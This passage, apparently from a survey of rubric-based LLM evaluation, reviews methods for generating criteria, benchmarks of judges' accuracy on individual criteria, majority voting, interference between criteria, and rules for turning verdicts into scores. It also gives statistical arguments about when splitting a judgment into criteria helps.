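| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
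| Prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Chasing the Tail (an earlier method) | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Full method, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Full method, correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, showing sample responses to the rubric's author added 24 points, and the rest of the method added another 6.5. In the other three comparisons, rubrics written from sample responses scored slightly below no rubric, and only the full method did better than no rubric.

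The results also depended heavily on which models wrote the sample responses. With GPT-4o writing the criteria, the full method scored 73.3% on JudgeBench using samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% using Gemini's alone, 62.3% using GPT-4o's alone, and 60.3% using those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Shen and colleagues credit the variety of reasoning styles. A simpler possibility is that the samples served partly as reference answers. Many JudgeBench questions have right answers, Gemini was a stronger model than GPT-4o, and a model that sees a correct solution can write the answer into a criterion.

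The weights are less certain to help than the samples. With only 350 pairs, the standard error of each JudgeBench figure is about 2.4 points, which makes a 3.3-point gain over equal weights hard to interpret. The 2.5-point gain on PPE is more convincing because the set is much larger. However, when Qian and colleagues applied the same formula to a fixed set of criteria and verdicts, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and rose from 73.0% to 73.3% with another.

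### The stronger-model filter

The first filter in step 3 deletes any criterion that the weaker model meets more often, on the assumption that such a criterion must be wrong. Suppose that GPT-4o, asked about a medicine, confidently gives an exact dose, while Llama 3 8B gives a vaguer answer and tells the user to check with a pharmacist. The filter would delete "tells the user to check with a pharmacist", the one criterion that would have caught the stronger model's mistake.

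Shen and colleagues defend the filter with evidence that GPT-4's verdicts agree well with human preferences. That evidence is about GPT-4 as a judge, but the filter uses GPT-4o to write responses. Even a model that writes better responses overall may be worse on particular points. Shen and colleagues concede that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. They call it a sanity check and recommend switching it off in such areas or comparing several strong models.

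An independent test fits this warning. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran the method with equal weights on nine evaluation sets, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to judge. The method averaged 71.6%, against 71.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. It beat the direct rubrics on mathematics and reasoning, but on a set of safety questions it scored 76.4% against their 86.1%. The experiment did not isolate the filter, so something else may have caused the gap. Still, safety is where one would expect a stronger but less cautious model to mislead.

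Tkachenko and colleagues use a softer version. They calculate the share of a stronger model's responses that meet a criterion, subtract the share for a weaker model, and drop the criterion only if the result is below −0.10. For each prompt they have only five responses from the stronger model and three from the weaker one. If the stronger model meets a useful criterion 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%, this rule would drop the criterion by chance about one time in six, even if the judge made no mistakes.

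### Better and worse responses

Contrastive methods give a model two responses, one better than the other, and ask what makes the difference. *OpenRubrics* (2025) used pairs in which one response had been chosen over the other, had a model write criteria from the contrast, and kept only the rubrics whose verdicts matched the original choice. It then trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Auto-Rubric (2025) proposes criteria, evaluates them and revises them. *Chasing the Tail* compares responses that are all good, so that its criteria capture differences between strong answers.

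Criteria can match the original choice for the wrong reason. If only the preferred cover letter happens to be under 250 words, the criterion "is under 250 words" selects it and passes the check. A large collection of pairs can expose this problem because the preferred response will sometimes be the longer one, but an instance-specific rubric may be based on only one pair.

The published comparisons of these methods disagree. In the table above, Chasing the Tail was barely better than showing the author sample responses. When Yang, Pan and colleagues tested it, it averaged 76.0% and was the best of the existing methods, 4.5 points ahead of Recursive Rubric Decomposition. The two teams used different models, and the second team gave half credit for ties. In the second team's test, the trained rubric writer from *OpenRubrics* averaged 67.0%, worse than prompting a larger model without that training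 directly, although it did better on ordinary chat. A method's rank depends on the models and questions in the test, so a lead of a few points in one paper is weak evidence that the method is better in general.

### Borrowing rubrics from similar prompts

Dhole and Agichtein retrieve rubrics, rather than the usual documents containing relevant facts. For each new health question, their method finds the 20 most similar questions in a HealthBench training set and gives the model the physicians' rubrics for them. These rubrics show the model what physicians tend to ask for, but it gets no medical source to check its criteria against.

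In one example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards advice to arrange transport with the staff, and specific measures for heavy bleeding or a prolapsed cord. The model's own rubric, written from the question alone, covers urgency and transfer but omits most of the practical measures. With borrowed rubrics, the model adds criteria on monitoring, hydration and preparing for transport, but it also repeats itself.

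The rubric written from the question alone has a worse problem, because five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points. One takes away 4 points if the response "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. A judge that applies this literally will deduct 4 points from a good response. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that did everything right would score 0.

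If such mistakes were common, they would explain an odd result in the same study. On 300 HealthBench questions, the physicians' own responses averaged 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics but −0.035 under the model's prompt-only rubrics. Borrowed rubrics, which show the correct way to phrase a penalty, brought the average to 0.408. They also raised the rank correlation with scores under the physicians' rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55. Twenty rubrics chosen at random raised it only to 0.47, so part of the gain came from seeing the format and part from the similarity of the questions.

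Dhole and Agichtein also counted how many criteria in each list had no match in the other, using a fairly loose similarity threshold. With retrieval, the model missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of the model's criteria had no match in the physicians' list, also down from 56%. The share of near-duplicate pairs rose from 13% to 17%. The model, Qwen3-14B, is small by current standards, and a stronger model would probably make fewer sign errors.

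### Testing a criterion on responses written for the purpose

Yang, Pan and colleagues drop the assumption that one model always writes better responses. They test each new criterion by changing a response so that it meets or violates only that criterion, then asking a model which version is better.

The first test starts from a response that meets the whole rubric, including the new criterion. A model edits it as little as possible so that it violates only the new criterion. If the criterion matters, the original should be better. But this test is too easy to pass. For example, a question might ask which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion might be "checks the options in at least two separate steps". Removing the steps leaves a bare answer with no explanation, which looks worse, so the criterion passes even though two steps are unnecessary.

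The second test therefore starts with the best response a model can write without meeting the new criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". The model then edits this response to add the two steps. The edited response is no better, so the criterion fails. A criterion enters the rubric only if it passes both tests.

Yang, Pan and colleagues tested whether looking at responses helps a model judge rubrics. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from existing benchmarks and asked a model which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' texts and 91% of the time when it compared responses written to satisfy each rubric. The full method averaged 79.2% on the nine evaluation sets, against 74.3% for a version that compared only the rubrics' texts.

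A model that can tell which response in these pairs is better may still need a rubric for other comparisons, because the pairs differ in only one respect and are easier to judge than responses that differ in twenty. The method still fails where the comparing model can't recognise quality, and Yang, Pan and colleagues give complex code as an example. On the coding questions in JudgeBench, the method scored slightly below Chasing the Tail. Every round also adds computation, because each prompt needs its own set of written and edited responses.

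### Criteria that separate responses for the wrong reason

A criterion can distinguish between responses and get consistent verdicts from judges even if it is irrelevant to the task. "Is at least 400 words long" would often do both. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues measured how often this happens. For 750 prompts, they had a model produce several revisions of a rubric. They chose among these using two judges and six sample responses of varying quality, favoring criteria whose scores varied between responses but agreed between judges. Of the selected revisions, 17.8% failed a check of their validity for the task.

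Qian and colleagues therefore put the validity check first. Their method, ARTS-Hybrid, starts from overall quality and repeatedly splits it into narrower criteria. At each split, a model rejects any set of new criteria that is unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and only then does the method use the six responses to choose between the remaining sets. The order matters because the measure of variation ignores direction, so a criterion that bad responses meet more often than good ones would count as useful.

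Checking validity first necessarily reduced invalid selections to zero, because the same check defined "invalid". Accuracy is the better test. On the 750 pairs, it was 48.1% with directly written criteria, 49.0% when the sample responses alone decided, and 49.9% with both steps. These differences are too small to mean much. Removing the validity check from the full method had a clearer effect. Accuracy fell on all four benchmark sets tested, and on one set of chat questions it fell from 64.3% to 50.4%. On JudgeBench, the full method beat using no rubric by 1.1 points (four of 350 pairs) with GLM-4.7-Flash as the judge and by 8.5 points with Qwen3.5-397B.

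### Model-written and human-written criteria

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to compare rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. It has 1,147 pairs of responses, selected because they were hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse response is better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. Judges without a rubric scored between 40% and 47%, below chance because the pairs were chosen to mislead them. Methods in which a model writes a rubric first reached about 58%.

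The researchers then replaced the model-written rubrics with the human ones, keeping the judges and prompts the same, and found a 27% gap in accuracy. Stronger models used the human rubrics well but gained little from writing more or longer rubrics of their own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models check stated requirements well but fail to infer unstated ones, such as rest breaks on the walking tour.

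The comparison was fair in one respect, because people and models both wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone. But models write their weakest rubrics this way, so the gap does not apply to methods that show the model sample responses or borrowed rubrics. The pairs were also unusually hard, and the gap is probably smaller on everyday prompts.

Newer methods come closer to expert rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's responses from a weaker one's. They then look for gaps, partly by having one model write a response that meets every criterion and a second model, which sees only the task and the response, list what is still missing. This automates Wiggins's test of whether a student could meet every criterion and still do the task badly. They report that across five benchmarks, their rubrics ranked responses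 in an order 9% closer to the experts' order than the best competing method did. However, they tested their own method, and agreement with experts also rewards copying the experts' mistakes. The last section described such mistakes even in a smaller benchmark related to HealthBench.

Rubrics also depend on which model writes them. In GER-Eval, a study by Chen and colleagues, a model's rubrics were consistent with one another but differed from those of other models. Changing the model that writes the rubrics may therefore change what the benchmark measures.

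Experts also miss valid criteria. Qian and colleagues compared model-written criteria with expert ones for 1,500 prompts from HealthBench and RubricBench. When the model built its rubric by repeated splitting, it covered 57% of the experts' criteria according to one judge and 44% according to another. The same judges found that 11% and 27% of the model's criteria, respectively, were valid, relevant and absent from the experts' list. The wide difference between the judges shows that these counts are uncertain, but they still give experts a reason to start from a model's draft, provided that somebody checks the signs.

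## Grading each criterion and combining the results

A judge decides whether an output meets each criterion, and then either a formula or the judge combines the verdicts into a score. Both steps can introduce errors, even when the criteria are good.

### How often a judge gets one criterion right

Most tests of model judges have them pick the better of two responses, which gives little evidence of whether a judge can check a single requirement. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured that ability with 3,486 cases. Each case has an instruction, a real response from an open model and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. The criteria come from existing instruction-following benchmarks, and people wrote or checked every criterion.

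Pan and colleagues used other models to find the difficult cases and to label them:

1. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each grade a response on its whole checklist at once. The researchers discard every criterion on which all four agree.
2. The same four judges grade the remaining criteria one at a time and give reasons. If they now agree, the criterion joins the easy subset (2,034 cases).
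3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons on the criteria still in dispute. If both reach the same verdict, the criterion joins the hard subset (1,452 cases). The researchers discard the rest.

The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that guesses, or always answers "met", scores 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.41% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard one. On the hard subset, GPT-5.1 scored 72.28% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04%.

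Some judges' scores on the hard subset are not neutral, because those judges helped select or label the cases. The four selecting judges disagreed on every hard case, so at least one of them was wrong each time, which partly explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.65%. The top score, 84.81%, went to o3, which helped write the labels. People who checked 160 cases from both subsets agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so a judge that matched them exactly would score only about 85% on such a sample. GPT-4o took no part in the selection or labelling, so its poor result is harder to attribute to how the subset was built.

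*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a benchmark labelled entirely by people. It has 1,615 criteria for research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 843 for records of a coding agent's work, which average 49,400. Two groups of annotators labelled every criterion separately and agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.81). The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

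Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges, including the leading models of spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on coding, with 89.4%. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively, but their own answers had helped determine the final labels they were scored against. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as trained annotators. Small models can be far less accurate, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on the reports.

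Pan and colleagues kept only criteria that had caused a dispute, while Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. A typical rubric has both disputed criteria and clear, verifiable ones, so a judge's accuracy in practice probably falls between its results on the two benchmarks.

Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes. A judge may accept partial evidence as sufficient. GPT-5.4 did this when a criterion required the agent to combine similar tests and the agent had combined only some of them. A judge may also add a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a safeguard correctly because the answer never called the safeguard necessary. DeepSeek V4 Pro even replaced a requirement, accepting English output because the user had written in English, although the criterion required Chinese.

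A little algebra shows what such mistakes do to a score. Suppose a response truly meets a share $t$ of the criteria on an unweighted checklist. Let $r_+$ be the probability that the judge recognises a met criterion and $r_-$ the probability that it recognises an unmet one. The expected score is

$$t\,r_+ + (1-t)(1-r_-) = (1-r_-) + (r_+ + r_- - 1)\,t$$

Balanced accuracy $b$ is the average of $r_+$ and $r_-$, so the factor in front of $t$ equals $2b-1$. If $b$ is 0.9, a model that is really 10 points better than another will appear 8 points better on average. If $b$ is 0.56, as for GPT-4o on the hard cases, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. This assumes that $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the same for both models' responses.

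### Prompts, examples and repeated votes

Rewording the judge's instructions has unpredictable effects. Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a strict one, which tells the judge to accept only explicit and complete fulfilment, and a flexible one, which lets it accept equivalent wording. On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, although Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges in this test. They used only a fifth of the benchmark. If the proportions are the same as in the full set, this sample would contain about 29 failed coding criteria, so a few changed verdicts can move the result by several points.

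Adding five graded answers to the prompt helped Gemini 3 Flash a little when Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on students' chemistry answers. Its accuracy on 819 criteria rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, as the examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this grading task reached 86.8%, so training a dedicated judge may be worthwhile when the same few criteria apply to hundreds of answers.

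Another common remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right with probability $p$ on a criterion and the $k$ votes are independent, with $k$ odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If a judge grades a criterion correctly with probability $p$, independently each time, the majority verdict can be more or less accurate than a single grading. When $p$ is 0.8, the majority is correct with probability 0.90 for three votes and 0.94 for five. When $p$ is 0.4, these probabilities are 0.35 and 0.32. Repeated grading therefore reduces random mistakes, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when the judge usually misreads the criterion.

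Peng and colleagues saw both effects. Three votes improved all six judges on coding, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. On research reports, three votes improved five judges by less than one point and lowered the sixth by 0.2 points. More than five votes rarely added much, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and the majority of five votes was right 4.4% of the time.

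Combining votes from different models might correct mistakes that a single model makes consistently, since the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But the models on a panel need to be similarly good. Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini 3 Flash with two weaker models, one of which was right only 19.4% of the time, and the panel's exact accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

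### One call per criterion or one call for all

A judge can receive one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Separate calls are expensive when the output is long. Checking ten criteria against an average RuVerBench coding record takes about 494,000 input tokens in separate calls and about 50,000 in a single call, although model providers often charge less for repeated text.

Pan and colleagues found that grading each criterion in a separate call was more accurate than grading the whole checklist in one call. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, balanced accuracy was 82.17% with separate calls and 70.44% with the whole checklist. Having the judge write out its reasons before each verdict added about 7 points in either arrangement. However, the way the benchmark was built favours separate calls. It includes only criteria on which judges disagreed when grading whole checklists, and the labels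 for its easy subset are the verdicts that GPT-4.1 and the three other judges reached one criterion at a time. Qwen2.5-32B gives a fairer comparison because it was not used to select or label the cases. It scored 77.38% with separate calls and 69.90% with the whole checklist, though the selection of cases still biases this comparison against the checklist.

RuVerBench doesn't have this bias, and there the effect of grading criteria together depends on the material. For research reports, putting four criteria in one call changed the judges' accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. For coding, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five. That loss is suspiciously large. If GLM-5.1 started near its usual 80.8%, it would end up below guessing, which splitting its attention among criteria should not cause. Peng and colleagues assign random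 verdicts when they can't parse a judge's answer, so formatting failures may explain part of the loss.

In whole-rubric grading, the verdict on one criterion can also change depending on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this problem rubric interference. In one example, a judge graded a vague answer about business ethics that cited no source. The answer scored 3 out of 5 for factual support when the judge graded that criterion alone. When two other criteria were included, the factual support score fell to 2 and the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

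Researchers from Peking University and Tencent tested for interference between criteria in four ways. They compared a criterion's verdict alone with its verdict in the full rubric, compared small sets of criteria with larger ones, shuffled the order, and added irrelevant criteria from other conversations. Qwen3-32B gave identical verdicts when grading the criteria separately and together for only 36% of HealthBench responses. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated gradings by the same judge agreed at least 98% of the time.

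The 36% exaggerates the effect because a single changed verdict makes the whole response count as a mismatch. Qwen3-32B kept 88.7% of its individual verdicts. If changes were independent, a response with nine criteria would keep all its verdicts about 34% of the time. Interference also grows with rubric length. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria graded from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

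To reduce interference, the team trained judges to grade criteria in a joint call as they do in separate calls, a method they call Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). The judge grades all the criteria in one pass, and a program splits its answer into one passage of analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge is then given each passage with only the relevant criterion and computes the probability of every token. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's. A second training term keeps the verdicts and layout close to what the copy would produce given the whole rubric. The team also shuffled the criteria and sometimes added irrelevant ones during training.

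After training, the share of ResearchQA responses with the same verdicts in both modes rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench, the share rose from 22% to 34% for the same model but stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B. A judge trained only on ResearchQA also became more consistent on FLASK, whose criteria it had not seen.

Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate, and SARA assumes that separate calls give better verdicts than joint calls. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, the outside reference, on 72.9% of criteria in separate calls and 77.3% in a joint call. Llama 3.1 8B also agreed more in a joint call. SARA lowered Qwen3-8B's joint agreement with GPT-4.1 to 73.1% and raised that of the three other judges by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The team acknowledges that seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a judge. Separate calls are still safer for long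 records such as those of coding agents, but a joint call may lose little or no accuracy when the answer is short and the judge is capable.

### Locked rubrics and quoted evidence

Even with separate calls, a judge may interpret the same rubric differently from one output to the next. To prevent this, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called RULERS in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, and test it mainly on essays and summaries.

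First, a model converts the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items under a few broad traits, such as organisation and use of evidence. A program saves the checklist and computes a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change can be detected. The judge then uses the same checklist for every text.

Second, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supports its marks for each trait with word-for-word quotations from numbered sentences. A program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence cited. An essay with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on one trait has 6 of 10 possible points, which becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

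Third, RULERS adjusts these results to match how people score. It fits a regression on 200 human-scored texts to learn how to combine the traits. It then matches percentiles, so a text at the 70th percentile of the regression's results gets the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. This corrects for a judge that is too generous or avoids the ends of the scale.

Measured by weighted kappa, RULERS agreed with human scores more closely than four other methods did in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. On a set of school essays with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.46 for a judge that read the rubric and gave one score. The percentile matching and regression account for part of this gain, because the single-score judge's kappa rose to 0.54 when Hong and colleagues applied the same adjustment to it. On summaries, RULERS had almost no advantage,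 with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.39 for an adjusted checklist method.

It is less clear which parts of RULERS matter. Removing the locked checklist lowered agreement on the essays from 0.71 to 0.68, and removing the quotations gave almost the same result, but the standard errors of those two figures were above 0.04. Removing the percentile matching had the clearest effect, lowering agreement on a data-to-text task from 0.61 to 0.50.

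The quotation check catches invented evidence, but not a real quotation that fails to support the verdict. A quotation also can't show that something is missing from a response. A judge grading the chest-pain response could quote "minutes matter" for the criterion on urgency, but it has nothing to quote for the missing question about other symptoms. The adjustment needs 200 human-scored examples for one rubric, which is practical for a school essay task but not for HealthBench, where every conversation has its own rubric.

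### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded levels

RULERS grades each item on three levels, while RuVerBench allows only yes or no. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people can reproduce them, whereas a graded scale needs careful design and more subjective judgment.

Graded verdicts seem to be less stable than yes-or-no ones. In the interference tests, Qwen3-32B's separate and joint verdicts matched for 89% of HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, but for only 72% of the five-level criteria in ResearchQA and 70% of those in FLASK. Weighted kappa, which gives little weight to small differences, was also lower for both graded sets, at 0.65 compared with 0.78 for HealthBench, so small differences between levels probably don't explain the whole gap.

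The subject of a criterion may matter as much as its format. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded synthetic chatbot conversations, a yes-or-no criterion on factual accuracy had a kappa of 0.64, while a graded one on naturalness had a weighted kappa of 0.72. The two kinds of kappa aren't directly comparable, and only one criterion was yes-or-no, but the result doesn't support using yes-or-no questions for everything.

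In the chest-pain rubric, the emergency criterion carries 5 of the 10 positive points, so one wrong yes-or-no verdict moves the score by 0.5. Adding a middle level worth half credit would reduce the effect of a one-level mistake to 0.25, but a response that advises the user to "see a doctor today" might then earn 2.5 points for advice that could be fatal. The rubric's author could instead write two yes-or-no criteria, "urges medical care the same day" for 1 point and "tells the user to call emergency services now" for 4. Together they form a three-level scale, and the author decides how much the middle level is worth.

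### Turning verdicts into a score

The formula from the first section divides the net points by the positive points available, so the chest-pain response scores 3 / 10, or 0.3. Another approach is to give credit for every fault that a response avoids. The negative criterion becomes a positive one, "does not name a diagnosis as certain", worth 4 points. The response then earns 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 of the 14 points available, or 0.5.

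The response and the verdicts are the same, and only the arithmetic has changed. Let $S$ be the net points, $W_+$ the total of the positive weights, and $W_-$ the total of the penalties, written as a positive number. The two scores are

$$\frac{S}{W_+} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S + W_-}{W_+ + W_-}$$

Both increase linearly with $S$, so they rank responses to the same prompt in the same order. Averages over different prompts can still rank differently under the two rules, because the size of the shift depends on each rubric's penalties. An empty response scores 0 under the net-points rule. With credit for avoided faults, it scores 4 / 14, or 0.29, on the chest-pain rubric and 0.75 on a rubric with 10 positive points and 30 penalty points.

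Giving credit for avoided faults has advantages too. The score never falls below 0, so negative scores don't have to be raised to 0, which would erase the difference between a useless response and a dangerous one. This method also works for a rubric with only penalties, where it gives the same result as the special rule in Rao and Callison-Burch's software. The choice of rule can also affect training, which a later section covers.

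Neither rule can express that one requirement matters more than everything else together. A mandatory criterion does this by setting the score to 0 when the response fails it. The table shows five responses under both rules, and under the net-points rule with two possible mandatory criteria:

| Response | Net points | Credit for avoided faults | Emergency call mandatory | Certain diagnosis forbidden |
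|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: emergency call, urgency, certain diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Emergency call only | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three positive criteria, but a certain diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Urgency and symptoms, but no emergency call | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Making the emergency call mandatory separates two responses that would otherwise tie at 0.50, one of which never tells a person with chest pain to call for help. Forbidding diagnoses stated as certain puts the short, safe response above the fuller one that claims to know the cause. But it also gives the original response, which may have saved the user's life, no higher a score than an empty one. A rubric author who finds this too harsh could cap the score at 0.4, for example, instead of setting it to 0.

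A judge's mistakes matter more on mandatory criteria. If a judge wrongly fails a mandatory criterion 10% of the time, it gives a score of 0 to 10% of good responses, or to about 27% if there are three such criteria. Extra votes are most useful on these criteria. Taking the majority of three independent votes reduces the 10% to 2.8% if the mistakes are random.

For a dangerous fault, the rubric's author might prefer a stricter rule. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can combine several judges' votes by majority, by unanimity, or by accepting a single vote. Suppose each of three independent judges catches a real fault 80% of the time and reports a false one 10% of the time:

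| Votes needed to record the fault | Real faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

The formula also needs a rule for criteria that the judge can't assess. Two options are to leave the criterion out or count it as zero. If the judge can't tell whether the chest-pain response explains the urgency, the score is (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.13, without the criterion and 0.10 with a zero. If it can't tell whether the diagnosis is stated as certain, both options remove the penalty and raise the score from 0.3 to 0.7. It is safer to have a person check any serious negative criterion that the judge leaves undecided.

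### When the judge forms the overall score

The judge can also read the whole rubric and return an overall score, as in WildBench and in the single-score method that Hong and colleagues used for comparison. The weights then only guide the judge. One judge might give the chest-pain response 8 out of 10 because the user will call an ambulance, and another might give it 3 because of its false certainty. The rubric allows both scores, and nobody can recalculate either one from the verdicts.

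A judge's freedom to form its own score helps when the rubric is incomplete. Unlike the formula, the judge can mark down a response that meets every criterion but suggests a harmful dose of medicine. It can also depart from badly chosen weights, which a later section examines. But the same freedom allows a preference for length or a confident tone to influence the whole score, whereas separate verdicts at least confine such a preference to the criteria it affects.

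RULERS compromises by having the judge grade the individual items and using a regression fitted to human scores to set how much each trait counts. Because the regression includes products of pairs of traits, it can also learn that strong organisation counts for little when the content is poor. With four traits, it has at least 14 terms to estimate from 200 essays, so it will fit some noise.

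## Whether splitting a judgment makes it more reliable

Separate verdicts use more text than one overall score, and often more calls to the judge. They are worthwhile only if the combined score is better than the one the same judge would have given in a single step. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2024 and found large gains, large losses and no difference.

### The argument for splitting

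The case for decomposition usually rests on three premises:

1. Each criterion is easier to decide than overall quality.
2. The judge's errors on different criteria are largely independent, so many of them cancel out.
3. The criteria together add up to quality.

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package with ten published checklist methods, states that yes-or-no questions avoid the order effects of pairwise comparison and the subjectivity of numerical scales.

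To see how much independence could contribute, suppose a judge compares two cover letters on 11 criteria, and each criterion picks out the better letter 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of the 11 verdicts is right about 75% of the time. If the errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ verdicts are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

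independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 11 verdicts are worth 11/4, or 2.75, and even three independent verdicts would give a majority that is right only 65% of the time. Adding more criteria hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here. A holistic judge that picks the better letter 70% of the time would therefore lose to 11 independent verdicts but beat any number of verdicts this correlated.

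Errors on different criteria can easily be correlated. A judge that likes a confident tone may mark the same letter up for persuasiveness, organisation and professionalism. If it misreads which job the letter is for, it will score several criteria wrongly. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues found signs of such a shared impression in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). On three sets of school essays, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with its own scores on separate criteria at a Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.84, while human overall scores agreed with human scores on separate criteria at 0.59 to 0.68. This is partly because GPT-4o gave both kinds of score, while different people gave the two sets of human scores.

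The other two premises are also only partly true. "Names the employer" is easier to decide than "is a good letter", but "explains convincingly why hospital experience suits a school" is hardly easier. As the last section described, good judges are right about 95% of the time on clear criteria but can do little better than guessing on disputed ones.

People's verdicts on individual criteria also don't closely match their overall opinions. Three experts gave 250 responses from the InFoBench benchmark an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no for each requirement in the instruction. Huynh and colleagues found a tau of only 0.53 between the two sets of ratings. The experts evidently cared about things that the requirements left out, or cared about some requirements more than others.

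### A bound on the judge's error

Shen and colleagues put the argument for splitting into mathematical form to justify Recursive Rubric Decomposition, their method for writing criteria. Each criterion casts a vote for one of two responses, and the judge adds up the weighted votes. Let $w$ be the list of weights and $\mu$ the list of edges, where a criterion's edge is its average tendency to vote for the better response. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the votes' errors. If the errors behave in the same way whichever response is better, the bound is

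$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The numerator grows as criteria with a real edge join the rubric, and the denominator grows as their errors become larger or more correlated.

The bound assumes that every criterion favours the better response on average, even if only slightly. It also assumes that the errors have a limited spread and that no two criteria make exactly the same errors.

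The bound is loose for the 11 criteria in the cover letter example. A vote that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and a variance of 0.96. With equal weights and independent errors, the bound on the judge's error rate is 80%, while the true rate is about 25%. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, the bound rises to 94%. With 100 criteria, it is 12% if the errors are independent but 93% if their correlation is 0.3. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, but it does show that adding criteria barely helps when their errors are correlated.

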